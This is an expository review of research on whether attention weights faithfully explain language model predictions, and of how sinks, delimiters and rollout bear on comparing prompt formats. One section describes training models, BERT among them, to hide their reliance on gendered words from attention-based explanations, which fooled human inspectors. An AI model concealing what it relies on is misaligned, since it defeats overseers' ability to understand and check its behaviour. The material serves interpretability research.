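Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output long before anyone used them to compare prompt formats. The debate grew quickly in 2019, and most of the experiments used small text classifiers that assign a label, such as "positive review", using a single attention layer. The exact numbers don't carry over to current language models, but the tests and several of the objections do.

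The typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each word $t$ it produces a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that also holds information about the surrounding words. The attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model computes its prediction from the weighted sum:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t\,c_t\Big),\qquad c_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

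Here $\theta$ is a learned vector, $c_t$ is the score that the state at word $t$ would give on its own, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. All the information from the text goes through this one sum. These classifiers should therefore be a fairly easy case for attention as an explanation, since a current language model has many more routes from a word to the answer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the debate rested largely on classifiers and extends the question to models that generate text.

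### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words mattered. They used two such measures, gradients and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes a word, reruns the model and records how much the output changes, so it tests reliance on a single word.

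For each text, they computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each measure. This statistic takes every pair of words and checks whether both measures put the two in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if they do so half the time. The table gives the averages for three datasets, with one value for each of the two classes:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrent network, gradient |
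|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47 and 0.38 | 0.44 and 0.38 | 0.68 and 0.68 |

A τ of 0.40 means that attention and the gradient order about 70 percent of word pairs the same way. At a τ of 0.08, the figure is 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

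Agreement was much better in the last column, which comes from a model with an attention layer but no recurrent network, so each state holds information about only one word. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network reduces agreement because it mixes words together before the attention layer weighs them. Current models do this mixing in dozens of layers, so in this respect they resemble the BiLSTM more than the simpler model. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists assumptions behind attention maps, including that a position in a deep layer still represents its own token.

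Adding up weights over a whole segment solves part of this problem, since information that moves from "architect" to "Gehry" stays within the triple. It doesn't help when information has moved from the triple into a later segment.

Weak correlations could also come from noise, since most words in a long document hardly matter and any measure ranks them almost arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two agreed better than attention and leave-one-out did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace still grant that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

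*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) looks back on the dispute and reports a more basic objection, which Neely and colleagues raised in 2021. Agreement with another importance measure is a good test only if that measure is nearly right, and importance measures often disagree with each other. The objection is fair when the other measure is the gradient, but weaker when it is leave-one-out, which measures reliance directly.

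### Removing the largest weights first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard. They ignored the mixing in earlier layers and tested only whether attention weights show which hidden states mattered to the rest of the model. Using classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted the rating in a review, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classifier's final step.

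Some of these models attend to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention changed their decisions in only 9 to 14 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5 percent for a random sentence. Serrano and Smith think the decision usually stayed the same probably because several sentences each contained enough evidence. Similarly, a prompt that states the same fact as a triple and as a sentence gives a language model two pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own.

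They then removed attention weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision flipped. If attention ranks states by importance, this count should be small. They compared this count with the counts for removing weights in random order, in order of the gradient with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight.

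Removing weights in attention order often flipped the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order. But in every model that mixed words before the attention layer, gradient order flipped the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. In models that attended to hundreds of individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove all the large weights and many small ones before the decision flipped. When they took out the mixing step, the decision flipped after far fewer removals, and attention order did about as well as gradient order or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern.

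*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the removal test and added two findings. LSTMs trained to keep their hidden states more distinct flipped much sooner, which supports the idea that mixing was the cause. On question answering, even an ordinary LSTM flipped quickly, which is mildly encouraging for studies of prompt formats because most of them use question answering.

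The count works poorly for language models, as Serrano and Smith warned. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its output may switch from "Frank" to "The" without the model having lost the fact. A flip is more meaningful in a classifier with only five possible outputs. For language models, the fall in the answer's log-probability is a better measure. Removing attention weights from one layer also reveals less in a language model, because the same text remains available in all the other layers.

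### Different attention, same prediction

The second test by Jain and Wallace drew the most criticism. They kept a trained model's hidden states, replaced its attention weights, and checked whether the prediction changed. First they shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for the most different weights $\tilde\alpha$ that leave the prediction almost the same:

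$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. When there are two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in probability. The allowed change was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

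In one film review, the BiLSTM gave much of its attention to "waste" and rated the review 0.01, which is very negative. The search found weights that favored "was" and gave the same rating. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in most datasets, Jain and Wallace found weights that barely changed the prediction but were close to the maximum distance from the originals. The clearest exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

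The formula for $\hat y$ shows how this can happen. If the recurrent network has spread information about the verdict across its hidden states, the states at "waste" and "was" may both have a score $c_t$ of about −4.6. However the attention weight is divided between them, the total is then about −4.6 and the rating about 0.01.

A question-answering example is even closer to the problem of prompt formats. The text was "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question was "Where is Sandra?" The model attended mostly to the second "garden". When the search moved the attention to the first "garden", the output changed by 0.003. Such a small change is to be expected, because both positions contain the correct answer.

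#### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but thought the search for alternative weights had too much freedom. An average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. The search also treated each text separately, and no single trained model had produced all the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had therefore shown that such weights exist for each text, but not that a working model would use them.

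Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the existence of an alternative doesn't make the learned weights uninformative. A second set of weights that produces the same output shows that the first wasn't necessary, but it doesn't change which weights the model used. They described attention as offering an explanation, though not the only one.

They proposed four tests of their own.

They retrained each model with equal weight on every word. If a model does as well this way, its learned weights aren't worth explaining. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey-or-baseball task. This also weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, because attention hardly matters on the dataset where they found the lowest correlations.

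Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much attention varies from that change alone. It varied little on SST but a great deal on discharge summaries without diabetes, so finding alternative attention patterns far from the original is less impressive for those summaries.

**Borrowed weights.** They gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, the simpler model should benefit. These are its F1 scores:

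| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The BiLSTM's | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| A trained adversary's | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were the most useful in all three, though only by a little on SST. Learned attention therefore carries some information about which words matter in general.

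Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible, instead of searching for new weights text by text. This is the fairest version of the original challenge, and the results were mixed. On IMDb, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.615 had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On the diabetes task, a JSD of 0.409 did not lower the score, but at 0.646 the score fell to 0.690, below that of the model with equal weights.

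As the last row of the table shows, the simple model performed poorly with the adversaries' weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter count this against the adversaries as rival explanations. But the IMDb adversary still classified reviews correctly, so its recurrent network must have moved the useful information to the positions that got the weight. The simple model processes each word in isolation, so it can't use information moved from other positions. Its poor performance shows that the attended words were uninformative in themselves. A heatmap over the words would hide this and give a user the wrong idea of how the adversary works.

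The two sides ended up agreeing more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation of a decision. For current models, the equal-weights test is perhaps the most useful result of the exchange, because it can rule out a measurement before anyone interprets it.

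### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further than looking for harmless alternatives. They chose words that a model needs and trained it to give those words almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective, where $A_I$ is the attention share of the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength:

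$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log(1-A_I)$$

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender from biographies that the researchers had labeled by pronouns alone. In a third, the researchers added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and treated every word of the review as forbidden. The table gives results in percent for $\lambda=0.1$, and its first column shows how well the model did without the forbidden words.

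| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Normal accuracy | Normal attention to the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
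| BERT, reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

Only the BiLSTM on reviews lost much accuracy. In the other rows, the models put almost no attention on the forbidden words but must still have used them, because they were more accurate than they could have been without those words. The difference was about three points for occupations and much larger in the rest.

The BERT rows matter most today because BERT is a transformer, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer so that information about the forbidden words couldn't pass into neighboring words. Only the special token that BERT uses for classification could attend to both groups. Penalizing the single head that attended most to the forbidden words worked as well as penalizing the average over heads, so inspecting the heads one at a time wouldn't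 have exposed the manipulation.

They traced how the simpler models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM passed information from the pronouns to nearby words before the attention layer. When they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still identified over 99 percent of the genders correctly. A model without a recurrent network fell to about 50 percent in the same test. Its vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer during training, so even a tiny attention weight produced a large contribution.

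That second workaround shows premise 3 of the inference from attention to reliance failing in practice. Vector sizes can matter even without deliberate training. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compared four measures of token importance in current transformers by removing tokens according to each measure and tracking how well the model still predicted the text. Raw attention weights did worse at every removal rate than a measure that also accounts for the value vectors.

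Pruthi and colleagues also tested translation from English to German, which is closer to what a language model does. The penalty cut the attention on the English words corresponding to each German word from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, but the translation score (BLEU) fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

None of this shows that ordinary training produces the same behavior, and nobody has a reason to train Vicuna or Mistral to hide their attention to triples. But a model can rely heavily on a segment that gets a low attention share, so a low share alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the segment.

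### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the dispute was about what an explanation is for. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a person, without being faithful, and vice versa. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that alternative explanations are not a problem for people who only want plausible ones, but that these people need to test their explanations on human readers.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Three graduate students looked at biographies with the model's attention highlighted, 50 for each type of model, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 percent of the predictions made with ordinary attention but for none of the penalized model's, although that model relied on gender too. They also rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions, giving ordinary attention 3.00 out of 4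 and the penalized model 2.67. The penalized model's highlighted words, such as "medicine", looked like sensible grounds for calling someone a physician.

A claim that a model relies on triples is a claim about faithfulness, and its plausibility to readers isn't evidence for it. This holds even if readers easily accept that short, uncluttered triples draw the model's attention and that the model therefore uses them more.

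A faithful explanation also need not be the only one. Suppose a reviewer calls a film both "a waste of time" and "unbearably dull", and either phrase would be enough for a negative rating. Highlighting only the first could be a faithful account of one sufficient reason, but it would mislead anyone who expected the rating to change if that phrase were removed. Jain and Wallace thought a model in that position should highlight all the sufficient reasons, but conceded that others might be content with one.

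The largest human study in the dispute, the misleadingly titled *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them a neural network's classifications of bird photos. Five groups also saw heatmaps of the image regions that mattered, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none. Participants then predicted when the network would be right or wrong. Those who saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Two of the other kinds of explanation helped, including one that shows what would have to change in a photo for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

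But Akula and Zhu use "attention" to mean any heatmap. Their network, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and the heatmaps came from methods such as computing gradients and removing image regions, so the study provides no evidence about attention weights. It suggests that people without training in the field learn little about a model from seeing which parts of an input are highlighted. A chart of attention shares by prompt segment might well have the same problem.

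### Methods designed to rank inputs

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute had skipped the obvious question of why anyone should use attention rather than saliency methods. Most of the papers were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user was usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already built saliency methods for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients when one could use the gradients.

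They describe three families of methods. Gradient-based methods include gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's own vector. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, while the product estimates how much the word contributed to the output. Propagation methods divide the output's score among the inputs, working backward layer by layer. Occlusion methods erase a word and measure the change in the output. All three account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in it.

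Attention's advantage in compute is small by comparison. Gradients need only one extra backward pass through the model, and occlusion needs only a few extra forward passes when the units are a few segments instead of hundreds of words.

Bastings and Filippova admit that saliency methods have faults. Erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Removing a complete triple or sentence should cause less of this problem, since the remaining text is still an ordinary prompt. They also accept that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile in itself, and that attention may matter more in some tasks than in classification. For instance, translation models perform much worse when their attention weights are made equal.

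More recent evidence supports their doubts about attention but not all of their advice. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested explanation methods on five language models in cases where they could tell which text a model had used. In one example, a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara according to one passage and in Calgary according to another, so the model's answer reveals its source. Attention weights and integrated gradients, a refined gradient method, both did poorly in most settings. The best method used attention only from heads with a demonstrated role in using the context.

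Even that method became less accurate with longer contexts. With two passages, both attention-based methods favored the earlier one, while integrated gradients and token removal favored the later one. This is another reason to vary the order of triples and prose.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed the literature in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), their position is that whether attention counts as explanation depends heavily on the task. The 2024 paper adds that neither side had conclusive theoretical support.

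### The same tests on a claim about prompt formats

Suppose a model answers "Frank Gehry" to the Gehry prompt, with attention shares of 0.12 on the triple and 0.20 on the sentence. An experimenter swaps the two shares and the answer stays the same. If both segments supply roughly the same vector $v$ to a head, their joint contribution is $0.12v+0.20v=0.32v$ both before and after the swap, and it would be the same for any other split of 0.32.

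The unchanged answer would show that the model's output didn't depend on that particular split. The output could still depend on one of the two segments, earlier layers could already have determined the answer, or the model could have learned the architect from its training data. The swap can show more only if the two segments name different architects. If the answer then stays with the triple's architect even when most of the weight moves to the sentence, the weights at that point don't determine which format the model follows.

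The correlation test needs many questions because a prompt with two segments gives only one pair to rank. For each question, a researcher would compare the difference between the segments' attention shares with the difference between the drops in log-probability from removing each one. Dai and colleagues report averages, but triples could get more attention on average even if attention were unrelated to reliance from one question to the next.

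To apply Serrano and Smith's test, the experimenter would block the most-attended tokens first, whichever segment they belong to, and track the probability of "Frank". If that probability falls no faster than it does when tokens are blocked in random order, attention does not indicate which tokens the model relied on.

The equal-weights test would be an easy way to check figures from the last layer. It would give every earlier token the same weight in that layer and run the questions again. If Vicuna's accuracy didn't fall, its usual last-layer weights weren't necessary, and reliance wouldn't be needed to explain the advantage of triples there. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their models with equal weights from the start, while Vicuna was not trained with them.

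Training eight copies of Vicuna to measure random variation would be expensive, but rewording the prompt and reordering its segments is a reasonable substitute. Triples had a 17 percent advantage in Dai and colleagues' mixed prompts, which would mean little if replacing brackets with dashes changed it by as much.

Researchers could run the borrowed-weights test by giving a second model the segment that the first model attended to most, then checking whether the second model can answer the question. Success would show that the segment contained the answer, but not that the first model had used the answer from that segment.

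Pruthi and colleagues' method would require prompts in which only the triples contain the fact. The experimenter would fine-tune a model to answer correctly while giving the triples almost no attention, and then delete the triples from the prompts. If accuracy is high before the deletion and collapses afterward, the model relies on the triples even though their attention share is near zero. The result would apply only to the fine-tuned model, but it would disprove any general rule that a segment with little attention has little influence.

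## Attention to delimiters and first tokens that carry little content

Most language models give much of their attention to tokens that contribute very little, mainly the first token of the prompt and some delimiters (the punctuation marks and line breaks that separate items). This happens without the special training that Pruthi and colleagues needed to produce the opposite mismatch, a large influence from a tiny attention weight. Delimiters matter for comparing formats because triples, JSON and tables contain many more of them than prose does.

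### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights sum to one, an attention head must distribute its full weight across the tokens even when nothing in the prompt matches its query. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in Llama-2-7B, most of this weight goes to the first token in every layer after the second. The paper calls such tokens attention sinks and suggests that early tokens take this role because every later position can attend to them.

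Xiao and colleagues tried to save memory by letting Llama-2-13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, and its perplexity was 5,158. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.) Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model relied on having some tokens at the start of the text, but what those tokens were made almost no difference.

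The two ways of testing reliance, removing text and altering it, give opposite results for a sink. If a prompt begins with the triples, masking them also masks the sink, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the facts. The experimenter can avoid this problem by altering the facts instead, or by putting a start marker at the front of the prompt and leaving it unmasked.

Sinks are strongest in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the attention heads that give the start marker at least 80 percent of their weight on average. The share of such heads was 46 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 78 percent in the 405B version. So at least 63 percent of all attention in the larger model must go to the start marker, and according to the paper, the figure for a typical prompt is almost 80 percent. Sinks also appear in BERT and in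 models that process images, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

A sink can easily distort a measurement. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, LLaMA-3.2-1B gave a token 95 positions back 87 percent less attention than a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions, attention appeared 3.7 times as high as at 5 positions, because the token measured at that distance could be the first token.

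### Why sinks form, and models without them

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can't do a certain simple task without a sink. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position and zero at every other position. If the head put its weight on ordinary tokens at those other positions, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but then the head couldn't output their average at the marked position. A one-layer model must therefore put nearly all its weight at those positions on the first token, which has no content. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. The paper also shows that ReLU attention, which lets all the weights be zero at once, solves the task without a sink.

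Some heads in real models work much like this. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is very small unless the previous token is an apostrophe. A head that looks up facts in triples might well behave the same way, putting most of its weight on the sink unless the question calls for a fact.

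Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit how much the tokens' vectors mix. When they changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B changed much more if the start marker had been removed. They also trained small models and found that sinks hardly formed with training texts of 128 tokens but became much stronger with longer ones.

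Models can also work without sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the vector at the current position. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the models did slightly better on most benchmarks.

Attention shares can still be misleading in a model with gated attention, because the weights don't show the effect of the gate. If a head gives the triples 90 percent of its weight but its gate is close to zero, the triples contribute almost nothing to its output. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token at least indicates that a head is mostly inactive.

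#### Relevance and the first token

Weight on the sink also depends on how useful the rest of the prompt is. Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions together with 20 documents and measured attention to the first token of the context in 16 heads of the 14th layer. The documents were either the top 20 search results, results 41 to 60, results 81 to 100, or random Wikipedia passages. The first token got more attention as the documents became less relevant, but nearly all of the rise came with the random passages.

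A content difference between formats could therefore look like a format effect. If a text generator omits the decisive fact, as may have happened in Dai and colleagues' prose, some heads may have nothing to match and put more weight on the first token instead. The prose would then receive less attention even if its format made no difference.

The sink doesn't absorb all the spare attention weight, though. Luo and colleagues found that some documents still got high attention when every document was irrelevant. They had to train their own system to attend to the instruction in such cases.

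### Weighting attention by vector length

The length of a value vector matters as much as its weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3, over three times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product. They take each value vector after the head's part of the output matrix, $W_O$, has transformed it, because that is the form in which it joins the position's vector:

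$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$$

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT adds a separator token after each paragraph and a classification token at the start. Earlier work had found that separators, commas and periods get very large attention weights, but that changing the weights on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions. Value weighting explains how both can be true. All these tokens generally contributed little, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

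Frequent words in general have short vectors in BERT, but their attention weights are unrelated to frequency. The correction therefore discounts "the" and "of" in prose as well as commas in triples, so it may not always favor prose.

The first token behaves similarly in language models newer than BERT. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. The token still gets a large attention weight because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

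For a whole segment, it is better to add the vectors first and measure the length of the sum, over all heads $h$ in a layer:

$$C_S(i)=\Big\lVert\sum_{h}\sum_{j\in S}a^{(h)}_{ij}\,v^{(h)}_jW^{(h)}_O\Big\rVert$$

Adding up the individual lengths would count two contributions of 0.3 in opposite directions as 0.6, although they cancel out. Adding the vectors before measuring the length avoids this error but still ignores how the resulting vector affects the model's output. A short vector that points toward "Frank" in the output could matter more than a long one that doesn't affect the choice of word.

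### Delimiters that may hold information

The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector can't contain any of the facts in the prompt. A bracket at the end of a triple can attend to the whole triple and everything before it, but it's less clear whether the bracket's vector stores any of that information.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that some delimiters carry very little information. In early layers, periods and newlines can attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does. A few numbers in their vectors then become enormous. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, which shrinks all the other numbers, so the attention heads receive almost identical vectors for these tokens. Such a newline after a triple would pass on hardly any information about the triple.

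In Llama 3 8B, these extreme values last until the model's final processing step, so they still affect attention in the last layer, where Zhang and Zhang measured it. In Llama 2 7B, they disappear one layer earlier. However, sinks don't require extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different kind of rescaling that mostly removed them, and its sinks were stronger than before.

Other experiments suggest that delimiters can hold a lot of information about the text before them. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) took a single token's vectors from all layers and trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. The reconstruction worked best from punctuation, prepositions and words like "the", and worst from nouns. Removing all punctuation lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 37.3 to 32.2 percent on BABILong, a test with facts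 scattered through long texts. But text without punctuation is harder to parse, so the drop doesn't show that the model had stored information in the punctuation.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested directly for stored information. They gave a model a text beginning "Dave is nice." and replaced the vector at the first period with the one from a text beginning "Ben is purple." Then they asked "Is Ben purple?" If the period summarizes its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read the second text. A version of DeepSeek did so about 60 percent of the time when they replaced the vector in layer 4, and about 20 percent of the time in most other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was almost absent in Gemma.

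They also set all vectors to zero except those at periods and question marks. GPT-2 still answered well when they did this in its last five layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because keeping only the question mark's vector was enough in those layers, and the model presumably gives its answer from that position.

These results partly conflict, but the experiments used different models and layers. A trained decoder with access to every layer may also recover details that the attention heads cannot pick up because of the extreme values. For a study of formats, it is probably safest to test what information delimiters carry in each model. The tests mainly covered periods, commas and newlines, so brackets, quotation marks and the vertical bars in tables could behave differently.

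### Tracing attention back to the input

If positions hold information from elsewhere, one could try to follow the attention back through all the layers to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both average the heads in each layer into one table of weights, $W_l$, and then account for the fact that a layer adds its output to the vector already there. They assume that half of the result comes from each:

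$$A_l=\tfrac12W_l+\tfrac12I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the vector that a position keeps. Attention rollout multiplies these tables together, $A_L\cdots A_2A_1$, which multiplies the weights along every path from the output position back to an input token and sums the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can reach each token, so the narrowest pipe limits each path.

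A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose a model has two layers and its prompt has three positions, in order: the triple, the sentence and the final colon. In layer 1, the sentence gives 0.6 of its attention to the triple and 0.4 to itself. The colon gives 0.1 each to the triple and the sentence and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, the colon gives 0.2 to the triple, 0.6 to the sentence and 0.2 to itself.

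| Measure, from the colon | Triple | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Three paths lead back to the triple, one direct, one through the sentence and one through the colon's own earlier vector. Rollout multiplies the two weights on each path and adds the products, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.22. Flow adds the smaller weight from each path, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.45. The sentence gets three times as much attention as the triple in the last layer, but its rollout is about the same as the triple's and its flow is lower.

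Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. These are the average rank correlations between that change and each measure:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
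| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention back to the input greatly improved its correlation with input gradients in the last layer, where most format studies measure attention. The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film reviews. Its last-layer correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

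Both methods omit the value vectors and everything that happens between attention layers. The even split between old and new information is an assumption, and averaging across heads can hide the ones that matter. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

Attention sinks make rollout much less reliable in a language model. Abnar and Zuidema warn that their methods favor early tokens when later ones are masked, and recommend correcting for how many positions each token can reach. That correction wouldn't remove the effect of a sink. Suppose every position in a 32-layer model gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention, as in Qiu and colleagues' ungated model. At each layer, rollout would move 23 percent of the share still assigned to other tokens to the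 first token. After 32 layers, all other tokens combined would have about 0.02 percent.

*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on text-generating models and found that it located the relevant words in reading-comprehension passages poorly, with 23.1 percent precision. *AtMan*'s own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect, reached 73.7 percent. Rollout also does not depend on which output the model is likely to produce, so it would give the same result for "Frank" as for any other first word of the answer. *AtMan* ruled out flow for large models because the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length.

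### Triples, JSON and tables

The triple (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry) has four delimiters. The same fact written in JSON with a label for each part has 19, counting every quotation mark, though a tokenizer may merge some of them. The sentence "Frank Gehry was the architect of Gehry Tower." has one delimiter, the period.

Suppose the triple has an attention share of 0.12, half of it on delimiters, and the sentence has a share of 0.20, with 0.01 on the period. All words have value vectors of length 1. If the delimiters' vectors, including the period's, have a length of 0.1, the triple contributes at most 0.066 and the sentence at most 0.191. The triple's attention share is 60 percent of the sentence's, but its maximum contribution is only about a third of the sentence's. If the delimiters have gathered information and their vectors have a length of 2, the maximums are almost equal,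 at 0.18 and 0.21, even though the attention shares haven't changed.

Delimiters also affect how much attention the words get, so counting only the attention to words wouldn't remove the delimiters' influence. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look up a key in a list of keys and values. Separating the examples with newlines instead of spaces raised attention to the correct key, relative to the other keys, by 25 percent.

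Delimiters can also change attention per token by changing the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the number of tokens in the same list of keys and values depended on the delimiter, and the model was less accurate with delimiters that produced more tokens (a correlation of −0.82). In LLaMA-2, the number of tokens was the same across delimiters.

According to Kwok and colleagues, JSON has the highest format overhead among table formats. They think this is why it did worse on questions that require calculating across several rows, although it did better on simple lookups. Because the model mixes information across tokens, a closing brace can hold information from the whole row, and a later cell's position may hold the column name as well as its own value.

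### Correcting a segment's share

Excluding the first token is easy and usually reasonable in a text model, as long as the researcher doesn't rescale the remaining weights. Excluding other sinks is riskier because they may hold content. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that image-processing models also develop sinks on image patches. According to an analysis it cites, the sink encodes global information and shapes the output.

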